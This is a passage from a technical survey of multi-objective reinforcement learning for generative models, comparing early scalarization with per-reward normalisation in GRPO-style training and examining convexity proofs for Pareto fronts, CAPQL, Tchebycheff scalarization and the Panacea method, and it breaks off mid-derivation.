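Suppose two rewards each have a weight of 0.5. In the first group, the four outputs score (10, 0, 10, 0) on reward 1 and (0, 1, 0, 1) on reward 2, so every output that scores high on one reward scores low on the other. In the second group, reward 1 is unchanged and reward 2 is (0, 0, 1, 1), which makes the two rewards uncorrelated.

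| Group | Output's rewards | Early | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 10, 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Opposed | 10, 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Opposed | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated | 10, 0 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Uncorrelated | 0, 0 | −1.09 | −1 |
| Uncorrelated | 10, 1 | +1.09 | +1 |
| Uncorrelated | 0, 1 | −0.90 | 0 |

In the opposed group, the weighted totals are 5 and 0.5, and early scalarization produces the same advantages as reward 1 alone. Normalising each reward first turns reward 1 into (+1, −1, +1, −1) and reward 2 into (−1, +1, −1, +1). These cancel, so the group contributes no update.

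In the uncorrelated group, early scalarization still gives reward 2 some influence. Gaining reward 2 raises an output's advantage by about 0.2, while gaining reward 1 raises it by about 2, in proportion to their scales. With normalise-then-sum, each gain raises the advantage by 1. In both groups, the standard deviations are 5 for reward 1 and 0.5 for reward 2, so their effective weights are 0.1 and 1, and one point of reward 2 counts as much as ten points of reward 1.

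The two methods also change direction on the opposed group at different weights. Early scalarization favours reward 1 until its weight falls below 1/11, whereas normalise-then-sum switches at 0.5. The early advantages are ±1 on either side of 1/11, however close the weight is to that point, because dividing by $\sigma_w$ removes the magnitude of the difference between the scalarized rewards. The normalise-then-sum advantages are $\pm(w_1 - w_2)$, so they shrink as the weights approach equality.

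The two orders respond differently to conflict between rewards. Early scalarization gives advantages a variance of 1 in every group whose totals differ. For normalise-then-sum, a formula in Olaleye and colleagues gives a variance of $(1+\rho)/2$ for two equally weighted rewards with correlation $\rho$ (here $\rho$ is not the probability ratio). This variance is 0 in the opposed group, 0.5 in the uncorrelated one and 1 when the rewards agree completely. If a batch contained only the opposed and uncorrelated groups, GDPO's batch step would double the uncorrelated group's advantages to ±2, so the prompts without conflict would dominate the update.

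### Scale dominance and the shared divisor

With early scalarization, a reward on a large scale dominates the sum in the numerator, as reward 1 does above. It also dominates the divisor, whose square is the sum of the weighted rewards' variances and covariances. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four outputs and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and the third is only weakly related to them, but the third's variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total because its scale is larger. The paper's method replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations. This changes how strongly the whole group moves the policy, but the balance between the rewards stays the same because the numerator is unchanged.

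Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, raise a second objection to the shared divisor. When rewards conflict, their negative covariance can push the divisor towards zero, and dividing by it then turns small differences into large advantages. For example, let the rewards be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0.9) with equal weights. The totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. The difference could easily be scoring noise, but early scalarization assigns +0.58 to the first three outputs and −1.73 to the last. Normalise-then-sum keeps all four advantages within about 0.05 of zero. Separate normalisation helps here, although early scalarization without the division would also keep the advantages small.

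### Merging different combinations of rewards

Liu and colleagues object to early scalarization mainly because it loses information. In their example of two outputs and two pass-or-fail tests, GRPO treats the pairs of totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) alike. They argue that (0, 2) should produce a stronger signal, because the better output passes both tests instead of one.

The argument about signal strength is sound, but the problem comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from adding the rewards. If two outputs differ by $d$ on any single reward, each lies $d/2$ from the mean and the sample standard deviation is $d/\sqrt{2}$, so $d$ cancels and the result is always ±0.71. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also observes that, with two outputs, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. Liu and colleagues show that without the division, (0, 1) yields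 ±0.5 and (0, 2) yields ±1. GDPO separates the two cases by adding ±0.71 for each test, so it counts the tests that an output wins but still discards the margin. A reward with scores of 0 and 100 would contribute the same ±0.71.

They also give an example with three outputs that all have a total of 1, from rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and claim that GDPO assigns non-zero advantages. By their formula, the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which sum to zero for every output. With any number of equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards in a group of three, the normalised sum is the plain total, centred and multiplied by a constant, because a reward has the same standard deviation whether one output passes or two do. Three equal totals therefore always give advantages of zero.

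Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove a more general version for rewards on a continuous scale. Their appendix fixes the rewards of all outputs but one and lets $s$ be the weighted total of the remaining output. The group's mean and standard deviation then depend on that output only through $s$, and so does its advantage:

$$A^{(1)}_{\text{early}} = f(s), \qquad s = \sum_m w_m r_m^{(1)}.$$

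Any two reward vectors with the same weighted total therefore receive the same advantage, and early scalarization maps a whole plane of reward combinations to one number. With separate normalisation, the mean and standard deviation of each reward depend only on that reward, which gives

$$A^{(1)}_{\text{norm}} = \sum_m w_m f_m\left(r_m^{(1)}\right).$$

Moving along the plane changes the terms of this sum by different amounts, and these changes generally do not cancel. The proof assumes that there are at least three outputs and that every reward varies across them.

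The first half of the proof hardly depends on normalisation. It holds for any algorithm that uses only the weighted total, even one that does not normalise, and for the objective $J_w$ itself. A user who gives two rewards equal weight has declared that (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are equally good. If the weights are taken literally, an algorithm that ranks one above the other introduces a preference the user did not express.

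As an example of that added preference, suppose there are four outputs and three equally weighted tests. Outputs 1 and 2 pass only the first test, output 3 passes only the second and output 4 passes only the third. Every output passes one test, so all early advantages are zero. Normalise-then-sum gives −0.05 to outputs 1 and 2 and +0.05 to outputs 3 and 4, because fewer outputs pass each of the last two tests than pass the first. A developer may welcome this extra pressure towards rarely passed tests, but the equal weights don't specify it.

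Separate normalisation also merges reward combinations, because it too produces a single number. In the uncorrelated group above, it gives (10, 0) and (0, 1) the same advantage, while early scalarization gives them different ones. Liu and colleagues count distinct advantages for larger groups, but this does not show that the distinctions match what the user wants. Both papers also report better training results with separate normalisation, though these gains may come from the change of scale rather than the extra distinctions.

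### Weights that change from prompt to prompt

The effective weight $w_m/\sigma_m$ depends on how much reward $m$ varies across the sampled outputs. Olaleye and colleagues point out that for pass-or-fail rewards in groups of four, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the scores are equal, so the effect is small. The effect grows with group size. Among 24 outputs, a test that only one output passes has 2.5 times the effective weight of a test that half of them pass.

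Continuous rewards have no such lower limit on their spread. If four edits score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 on preservation, normalisation gives them advantages of about ±1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. A reward that is identical across the group drops out, because its deviations are zero. Chen and colleagues rely on the small constant in the denominator to stabilise rewards that barely vary, but this works only if the constant is comparable to the spread. Olaleye and colleagues set it to 0.0001, which caps the effective weight at 10,000 times the stated one. The spread of the four preservation scores is 0.005, fifty times the constant, so the constant has almost no effect on their advantages.

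The spread also changes as the policy learns, which can move the trade-off far from the one that the weights describe. Suppose an editor chooses only the strength of an edit. Its samples scatter around a typical strength $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. Preservation is best at strength 0 and instruction-following at strength 1, and each reward is minus half the squared distance from its own ideal. With weights of 0.6 on preservation and 0.4 on the instruction, the weighted sum is highest at $\theta = 0.4$, and early scalarization stops there. Normalise-then-sum stops where

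$$\frac{0.6}{\sigma_1}\,\theta = \frac{0.4}{\sigma_2}\,(1 - \theta).$$

For large groups, where the measured spreads are close to their exact values, the solution is $\theta \approx 0.06$. The preservation reward is almost flat near its ideal, so its scores hardly vary there and dividing by $\sigma_1$ increases its weight. The effective weights at this point, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.94 and 0.06. With equal weights, the editor would have stopped at $\theta = 0.5$, so a modest change in the stated preference moves it almost all the way to one extreme.

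Suppose a second photograph needs only a slight edit, so the instruction's ideal is at 0.1 instead of 1. Under the same weights and sampling noise, normalise-then-sum stops at about 0.036. Giving up a little preservation on the first photograph would now gain about 15 times as much instruction-following as the preservation lost, but only 1.8 times as much on the second. An editor could therefore raise both average rewards by giving up some preservation on the first photograph and regaining it on the second. This means the trained editor is not Pareto-optimal and does not maximise any fixed weighted sum of expected returns. Early scalarization stops at 0.4 and 0.04, where this exchange rate is 1.5 on both photographs.

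Guarantees that weighted sums can reach the Pareto front assume a policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum, so they do not apply directly to training with per-prompt normalisation. Early scalarization in GRPO comes closer to this assumption but does not fully meet it. Its divisor $\sigma_w$ also varies by prompt, but it scales all the rewards for a prompt by the same factor. If the policy can adjust its behaviour on each prompt independently, this variation affects only the speed of learning. If the network shares parameters between prompts, it may give more weight to the prompts with the smallest divisors.

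Using one standard deviation per reward for the whole batch avoids the mismatch between photographs, because every prompt in the batch then has the same exchange rate between rewards. The weights still drift as the standard deviations change. If training converges, the final policy is a stationary point of a fixed weighted sum, but the weights in that sum depend on the final standard deviations as well as the user's choice.

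### Raw scales are arbitrary too

Supporters of separate normalisation can reply that the stated weights meant little even before normalisation. An instruction score runs from 0 to 10 only because someone wrote the judge's prompt that way, and a scale from 0 to 1 would have cut the reward's influence to a tenth. *Two is better than one* (2026) makes a similar argument for a language model whose rewards include a measure of its own certainty. Summing rewards at their native scales lets the one with the higher variance dominate, and according to the paper, normalising them separately lets the weights control the mix as intended.

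The reply shows that raw weights need a choice of units, but not that the units should change with every prompt. A developer can instead divide each reward by a constant fixed before training, such as the length of its scale. This is equivalent to choosing different weights, so training still optimises a fixed weighted sum, and the set of trade-offs available across all weights stays the same. In the earlier example of four edits, for a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, dividing the instruction scores by 10 gives the damaging edit A a total of 0.73, against a group average of 0.74. Edit A is nearly neutral on that scale, whereas early scalarization on the raw scores gave it +0.88 and normalise-then-sum gave it −0.40.

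Rescaling by fixed constants can also work poorly, because a reward may use only a small part of its nominal scale, and that part may shift during training. Normalising within each group adapts automatically, which matters most when nobody knows in advance how widely the scores will vary.

Neither approach deals with correlation between rewards. If two rewards always rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts what they share twice, even after normalisation. Olaleye and colleagues argue that how to handle this depends on what the weights are meant to apply to, and that no correction is needed if they apply to the raw rewards. Their method, WAS-PO, instead applies the weights to uncorrelated components of the normalised rewards, each chosen to stay close to one original reward.

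This correction can flip the sign of a reward's weight. For two rewards with weights $a \geq b > 0$, they prove that the less important one receives a negative effective weight exactly when the correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$. With weights in the ratio 1 to 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights on the normalised rewards are 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct but badly formatted answer scores higher than a correct and well-formatted one. In a mathematics task with nearly identical rewards for accuracy and format, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

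## Convexity proofs: when weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off

Normalising within each prompt lets the effective weights drift during training. If the weights instead stay fixed and training always finds an optimal policy for them, whether weighted sums reach the whole Pareto front depends on which policies are available. With only deterministic policies, the front can have concave regions that no weights reach. Allowing stochastic policies fills in these regions, so every Pareto-optimal trade-off maximises the weighted sum for some preference vector.

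### Filling a dent by randomising

In the earlier example, where the editor was limited to the return vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), no preference vector selects the compromise, (0.4, 0.4). If the editor can instead flip a coin for every request, following the (1, 0) policy on heads and the (0, 1) policy on tails, its expected return is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the compromise. With such mixing allowed, the front is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the compromise is no longer on it. With equal weights, every point on that segment has a weighted return of 0.5, the highest available.

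Weighted sums can therefore miss parts of the front if the policies are deterministic but suffice if the policies may randomise, so the two claims don't contradict each other. Randomising provides an alternative with better averages than the compromise, which no weights can find even then.

The same holds for any number of outputs. For a prompt $c$, the expected return on reward $m$ is

$$J_m(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x \mid c)\, r_m(x,c),$$

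which is linear in the output probabilities. A policy that follows $\pi_a$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise has the output probabilities $\alpha \pi_a + (1-\alpha)\pi_b$, so

$$J\left(\alpha \pi_a + (1-\alpha)\pi_b\right) = \alpha J(\pi_a) + (1-\alpha) J(\pi_b).$$

Every point on the straight line between two achievable return vectors is thus also achievable, so the set of achievable return vectors is convex. Averaging over prompts preserves convexity.

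### Policies that act over many steps

The argument for robots needs more care, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not average their returns. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, where it can go left or right into one of two rooms. Going left again in the left room earns (1, 0), going right again in the right room earns (0, 1), and anything else earns nothing. A policy that always goes left and one that always goes right have an average return of (0.5, 0.5). Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that chooses left or right with equal probability everywhere, which earns only (0.25, 0.25) because half of the robot's visits to each room end with the wrong choice.

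The proof averages how often each policy takes each action in each state. With discount factor $\gamma$, the discounted state-action frequencies are

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

and the return is linear in them:

$$J_m(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r_m(s,a).$$

A table of non-negative numbers $d(s,a)$ describes some policy exactly when the frequencies balance: the total for each state must equal what arrives there from the starting distribution $\mu$ and from other states,

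$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid tables is also valid. The policy that produces the average table takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $d(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d(s,a')$. In the example, only the left-going policy visits the left room, so the new policy always goes left there. Likewise, it always goes right in the right room. It flips a coin only in the hall and earns (0.5, 0.5), ignoring discounting.

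### From a trade-off to its weights

Let $v$ be a Pareto-optimal return vector in a convex achievable set. Consider all vectors that exceed $v$ on every reward. None of them is achievable, and they also form a convex set. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a line between them, or a hyperplane if there are more than two rewards. In symbols, some non-zero vector $w$ satisfies

$$w \cdot u \leq w \cdot b$$

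for every achievable $u$ and every $b$ that exceeds $v$ on all rewards.

No entry of $w$ can be negative, because increasing the corresponding entry of $b$ would then push the right side below any bound. Since $b$ can be arbitrarily close to $v$, $w \cdot u \leq w \cdot v$ for every achievable $u$. Rescaling $w$ so that its entries sum to one gives a preference vector under which $v$ has the highest weighted return.

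Conversely, every policy that maximises a weighted sum of returns with all weights positive is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. This holds in any class of policies, without assuming convexity.

### The result of Lu, Herman and Yu

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved both directions for stationary policies, which use the same action probabilities whenever they return to a state. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and discounting. According to them, researchers had thought for more than a decade that the set of values these policies can achieve was irregular, so they considered linear scalarization too weak to find the whole front.

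Earlier proofs of convexity covered other classes of policies. Lu and colleagues credit Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) with a proof for policies that may change over time, and Vamplew and co-authors with one for policies that pick a deterministic policy at random. Lu and colleagues also note that their own result follows from the convexity of the state-action frequencies, which Kallenberg proved in 1983.

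Their main proof instead uses the fact that changing the action probabilities in one state moves the return vector along a straight line. If a policy is not optimal for any non-zero weights, including negative ones, then combining small changes in several states can move its return vector in any direction. Adjusting the policy can therefore move its return vector in a straight line from one such vector to another, and every point between them is achievable.

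Their running example has two states and two actions. In state 0, action $a$ earns (1, 5) and action $b$ earns (5, 1). In state 1, $a$ earns (10, 1) and $b$ earns (5, 2). After either action the agent stays in its state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. From state 0, the expected return is 1.5 times the reward vector for the action chosen in state 0 plus 0.5 times the one for the action chosen in state 1. The four deterministic policies therefore have the following returns.

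| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Expected return | Weights on reward 1 that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| $a$ | $a$ | (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| $b$ | $a$ | (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| $b$ | $b$ | (10, 2.5) | none |

No deterministic policy dominates (10, 2.5), but no choice of weights makes it optimal. A stochastic policy that takes $a$ a quarter of the time in state 0 and always in state 1 earns (11, 3.5), which dominates it. The pattern is the same as in the editor example, but here neither the rewards nor the transitions were designed to produce a dent.

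The example also shows a practical difficulty, because almost every point on this front requires randomising, but mixtures are optimal only at the ties, where the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. Every other preference vector selects one of three deterministic policies.

### CAPQL: rewarding randomness

Lu and colleagues designed the CAPQL algorithm to remove these ties. It adds a bonus to every reward in proportion to the entropy of the policy's action distribution, a measure of how random its choices are. A mixture now has a higher return than the average of its parts, so the flat edges of the front curve outwards. They prove that each preference vector then has exactly one best return vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that these vectors together cover the whole front of the modified problem.

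With only two outputs, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an entropy bonus of strength 0.1, the best policy chooses the first output with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 - w_2)/0.1}}.$$

With the bonus, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give a probability of 0.73 instead of 1. A stronger bonus distorts the original problem more.

Lu and colleagues split the standard rewards of four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, into two to four components. They trained one preference-conditioned policy per robot with five random seeds and measured the average weighted return over ten random preference vectors. CAPQL had the highest returns on all four robots and varied less between seeds than the closest competitor, a continuous-action version of the earlier envelope Q-learning method. On the hopper, a stronger bonus made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped at 0.8, the largest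 value tested.

These tests support the claim that the bonus stabilises training, but they provide little evidence about coverage of the front. The other two baselines could choose among only two or five values per action dimension and stored 4,000 past transitions, while CAPQL stored a million. Lu and colleagues also kept all preference vectors within 22.5 degrees of what they call the unit vector, to ensure positive weights, so the scores did not reflect the extremes of the front. If they mean the direction of equal weights, the weights on the half-cheetah, which has two rewards, stayed between 0.29 and 0.71.

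### Deterministic policies and Tchebycheff scalarization

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, compared randomised and deterministic policies for tasks with episodes of fixed length. They prove that randomised policies produce a convex polytope, which is a convex set with flat faces and finitely many corners. Among randomised policies, the Pareto-optimal ones are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights. Among deterministic policies, every policy that maximises such a sum is still Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum.

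Tchebycheff scalarization can find such policies. It measures how far each expected return falls short of its ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimises the largest product:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_m\; w_m \left(z_m - J_m(\pi)\right).$$

For the editor with three deterministic policies, the ideal values are $z = (1, 1)$. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for (1, 0) and for (0, 1) but only 0.3 for (0.4, 0.4), so the rule selects the compromise. If the editor can randomise, (0.5, 0.5) reduces the largest weighted shortfall to 0.25.

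Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether deterministic or randomised. They also prefer it for randomised policies, because different weights can select different points on a flat part of the front. Their algorithms solve the problem only for randomised policies and leave open the deterministic case, where linear scalarization can fail to reach part of the front.

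A deterministic policy can also imitate a mixture if it serves many prompts. Suppose 100 equally likely photographs each offer the same three outcomes. An editor that produces (1, 0) on 50 of them and (0, 1) on the other 50 has an average return of (0.5, 0.5) without randomising. Varying the split gives every point $(k/100,\, 1 - k/100)$, so the dent almost disappears from the Pareto front of average returns. Deterministic output is therefore a smaller obstacle for a large and varied set of prompts than the single-photograph example suggests.

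If a policy's return vector, averaged over prompts, is best for some weights, and the policy can act independently on each prompt, then its behaviour on every prompt must be best for those same weights. Otherwise, changing the behaviour on one prompt would raise the weighted average. Lu and colleagues prove that a policy that is Pareto-optimal from one starting state is Pareto-optimal from all of them and on average, but they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. One prompt never leads to another, so their result does not apply here. An editor can be Pareto-optimal on each photograph separately and still be dominated on average, as happened earlier when per-prompt normalisation gave two photographs different effective weights.

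### Zero weights and unbounded exchange rates

Zero weights complicate both directions of the proof. A policy that maximises a weighted sum with a zero weight may be dominated, because the sum ignores one reward. Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions, in which $a_4$ scores (0.8, 0.7) and dominates all the others, including $a_2$, which scores (0.8, 0.2). Under the weights (1, 0), $a_2$ and $a_4$ are equally good, but any positive weight on the second reward breaks the tie in favour of $a_4$. Policies such as $a_2$ are only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy improves on every reward at once.

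Unlike in a weighted sum, positive weights in Tchebycheff scalarization don't rule out dominated actions. Qiu and colleagues define each ideal value as the highest achievable return plus a small margin. With a margin of 0.01 and weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.0099 for both $a_2$ and $a_4$, so the rule accepts the dominated action. Qiu and colleagues use a smoothed version of the rule to break such ties.

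Conversely, a weighted sum can select some Pareto-optimal points only if one weight is zero. Suppose the achievable set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal because no other point in the disc has a first return as high. Moving along the edge to about (0.995, 0.0998) gains about 20 units of the second return for every unit lost on the first, and a step a tenth as long gains about 200. For any positive second weight, a short enough step increases the weighted sum, so only the weights (1, 0) select this point.

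Geoffrion introduced a condition in 1968 that excludes such points. A Pareto-optimal point is properly efficient if there is a finite limit $M$ on these exchange rates: whenever another achievable point gains on some reward, it loses on at least one other, and the gain is at most $M$ times that loss. In a convex set, the properly efficient points are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum with all weights positive. A polytope has no curved edges, and all of its Pareto-optimal points are properly efficient. Qiu and colleagues can therefore state their result with positive weights, while the more general separating-hyperplane argument only guarantees non-negative ones.

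A smooth penalty in the objective produces a curved front. Language-model training often subtracts a KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The policy that is best for the first reward alone is then at a smooth peak. A small change from that policy barely lowers the first objective but usually raises the second noticeably, so the ratio of gain to loss is unbounded, as on the disc. Positive weights can therefore approach but not reach the ends of the front, where one reward has all the weight.

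### Panacea: a theorem for language models

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends the convexity argument to a preference-conditioned language model, and Golan and colleagues later appealed to the result for image generators. Panacea keeps the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to each. The correction is a sum of simple components, eight shared by all users and one for each reward. The strength of each reward's component is its preference weight times a learned factor. During training, the code draws random preference vectors and scalarizes one of three kinds of objective: the likelihood of example responses (SFT), reward minus a KL penalty (RLHF), or a loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (DPO).

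The theorem assumes that the trained model can maximise the scalarized objective for every preference vector. It also assumes that, for any fixed preference vector, some setting of the learned parameters can represent any given probability distribution over responses. Under these assumptions, Zhong and colleagues conclude that maximising the average scalarized objective over random preference vectors recovers the entire Pareto front "for almost every preference", with either linear or Tchebycheff scalarization.

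The proof for linear scalarization starts from the model's ability to represent every distribution, including a mixture of any two policies. Mixtures make the set of achievable objective values convex, so the points that weighted sums select are the Pareto front. Finally, if the model missed a part of the front that corresponds to a non-negligible share of preference vectors, its average objective would be below the maximum.

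Of the assumptions that Zhong and colleagues call easy to satisfy, the second is false if taken literally. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, whereas Zhong and colleagues report nearly 20 million parameters for a comparable correction to a seven-billion-parameter model. The proof can still hold under a weaker version of the assumption, in which the model closely approximates the mixtures that matter. For example, a mixture of refusing and answering needs a random choice only in the opening words. After that, the text shows which policy to continue, as the room did for the robot.

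The first assumption takes for granted much of what a user would want a theorem to prove. One set of learned parameters has to be optimal for all preference vectors at once, although each weight matrix can change only in proportion to the preference weights. Training must also find those parameters, but expected return is linear in the output probabilities and not in the parameters of a network, so gradient ascent may stop at a point that is not a maximum. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) pursue a weaker goal in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their goal is Pareto-stationarity, which requires only that no small change of the parameters improves all objectives to first order.

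Even if both assumptions hold, three steps of the proof need repair. The convexity lemma assumes that choosing between two policies by coin flip averages their values on all three objectives. This is true for expected reward, but not for objectives that contain log-probabilities. If two policies give a response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log-likelihoods average −1.20, but an even mixture of the policies gives the response a probability of 0.5 and a log-likelihood of −0.69.

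The error does not invalidate the separating-line argument, which still works if, for any two policies, some third policy does at least as well as their average on every objective. For SFT and RLHF, the ordinary mixture does this, because log-likelihood and the negative KL penalty are concave. For DPO, the mixture can fail, but we can instead raise the two policies' probabilities to the powers $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, multiply them, and rescale. The log-ratio between any two responses is then the weighted average of the original log-ratios, and the DPO objective is concave in these log-ratios.

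The next gap is that Zhong and colleagues equate the Pareto front with everything that some preference vector selects, which can fail when a weight is zero. Action $a_2$ in the example of Qiu and colleagues is a counterexample. This matters little for Zhong and colleagues' conclusion, since vectors with a zero entry make up a negligible share of all preference vectors.

Ties are a more serious problem. If the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a model that only produces the two end points maximises the weighted sum for every preference vector, and so also on average, but misses everything in between. In RLHF, the KL penalty prevents this because it leaves a single best policy for each preference vector. The theorem therefore holds for RLHF under its assumptions, but not for expected reward without a penalty.

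### Panacea's experiments

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea mainly with rewarded soups, a method that trains one model per reward and averages their parameters according to the preference vector. They compared linear with Tchebycheff scalarization only for two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO to train two versions of the Llama language model. The table shows two of their four measures: hypervolume, the volume of objective space that the solutions dominate (higher is better), and sparsity, which reflects the gaps between neighbouring solutions (lower is better).

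| Model | Measure | Rewarded soups | Panacea, linear | Panacea, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Hypervolume | 0.319 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 1 | Sparsity | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 | Hypervolume | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| Llama 2 | Sparsity | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Linear scalarization did better than Tchebycheff scalarization on all four measures for both models, though the differences in hypervolume are small and the comparison gives a single value for each. Tchebycheff scalarization should have had an advantage if the front had a deep dent. Its lack of one fits the convexity argument, but would also be expected if the front for these particular objectives happened to have no dent.

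Zhong and colleagues also note that the smooth convex fronts in their RLHF experiments agree with the theory. This is weak evidence, because the points that maximise weighted sums always lie on a convex front, even if the achievable set curves inward between them.

For three or more objectives, Panacea used only linear scalarization. With helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness as objectives, its hypervolume under RLHF was 17,097, against 13,519 for rewarded soups. Panacea then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with SFT on up to ten styles, including humorous, philosophical, formal and concise. With three styles, its hypervolume was 0.50, against 0.29 for rewarded soups. The corresponding figures were 0.38 and 0.14 with four styles, 0.33 and 0.08 with five, and 0.12 and 0.01 with ten.

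The ten-style test used 715 preference vectors whose entries were multiples of 0.25, so each vector gave weight to at most four styles. With five styles and multiples of 0.2, only one of the 126 vectors gave every style some weight. The experiments show that one model can handle many combinations of a few styles, but they don't show how well it balances all ten.

### Users who see one output at a time

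The convexity argument concerns averages, which an individual user may not care about. A user who scores each picture by the smaller of its two rewards would give 0 to every picture from the coin-flipping editor but 0.4 to the compromise. The dent still matters for this user, because no weighted sum of expected returns ranks the compromise policy highest.

Panacea's SFT experiments raise the same issue. Zhong and colleagues generated the training responses by asking a model to answer the same set of instructions in each style. Let $p_m(x \mid c)$ be the distribution of responses in style $m$. The weighted SFT objective is

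$$\sum_m w_m\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_m}\left[\log \pi(x \mid c)\right],$$

and the policy that maximises it is exactly the mixture $\sum_m w_m\, p_m(x \mid c)$. A user who asks for equal parts humorous and concise would, under perfect optimisation, get a reply in the humorous style half of the time and one in the concise style the other half. A trained model may blend the styles because its optimisation is imperfect, but the objective doesn't ask for it.

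A nonlinear rule can favour compromises within single outputs if it scores each output before averaging. Zhong and colleagues write their Tchebycheff objective for RLHF this way, with the largest weighted shortfall inside the expectation, but their theorem covers the version that averages first. They did not test the objective with RLHF because the ideal reward values are hard to determine.

Linear scalarization and the Tchebycheff rule can give a compromise response very different probabilities. Suppose a model can give three responses, scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the starting model gives each the same probability. With equal weights and a KL penalty of strength 0.1, linear scalarization gives the (0.4, 0.4) response a probability of 16%, and the Tchebycheff rule applied to each response gives it 79%.

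## From weights to trade-offs: ties, uneven spacing and limited networks

By the convexity theorem, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum. But a developer who tries many weights may still miss most of the front, because many policies can tie for best under the same weights, and changing the weights may not change which policy is best.

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with rewards (1, 0), (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 1), and may choose among them at random. The Pareto front consists of two straight edges, from A to B and from B to C. With weights $w_1$ and $1-w_1$, the weighted returns are $w_1$ for A, 0.8 for B and $1-w_1$ for C. B has the highest return when $w_1$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, A when it is above 0.8 and C when it is below 0.2.

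As in the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, the mixtures along each edge are optimal only when its endpoints tie, which happens at a weight of exactly 0.8 for A and B and exactly 0.2 for B and C. Randomly drawn weights almost never hit either value. A grid with steps of 0.1 includes both, but at a tie an optimiser can return one endpoint instead of a mixture. Even with perfect optimisation, a sweep of the weights can therefore find A, B and C but none of the mixtures.

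B is optimal for three-fifths of the weights, so behaving identically under different preferences is sometimes correct, yet methods such as D3PO add a diversity penalty against it. The boundaries also depend on the rewards' units. If the first reward ran from 0 to 10, B would be optimal only for weights between 0.02 and 0.29.

### How a KL penalty removes the ties

The KL penalty that gave Panacea's RLHF objective a single best policy for each preference vector also removes the ties here. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, describe the objective with a penalty of strength $b$ for leaving a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a single prompt, the objective is

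$$\sum_x \pi(x)\; w \cdot r(x) \;-\; b\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

To find its maximum, define the policy

$$\pi_w(x) = \frac{1}{Z_w}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,w \cdot r(x)/b},$$

where $Z_w$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi_w$ into the objective turns it into

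$$b \log Z_w - b\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi = \pi_w$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimal policy.

In the example, the odds of A against B are

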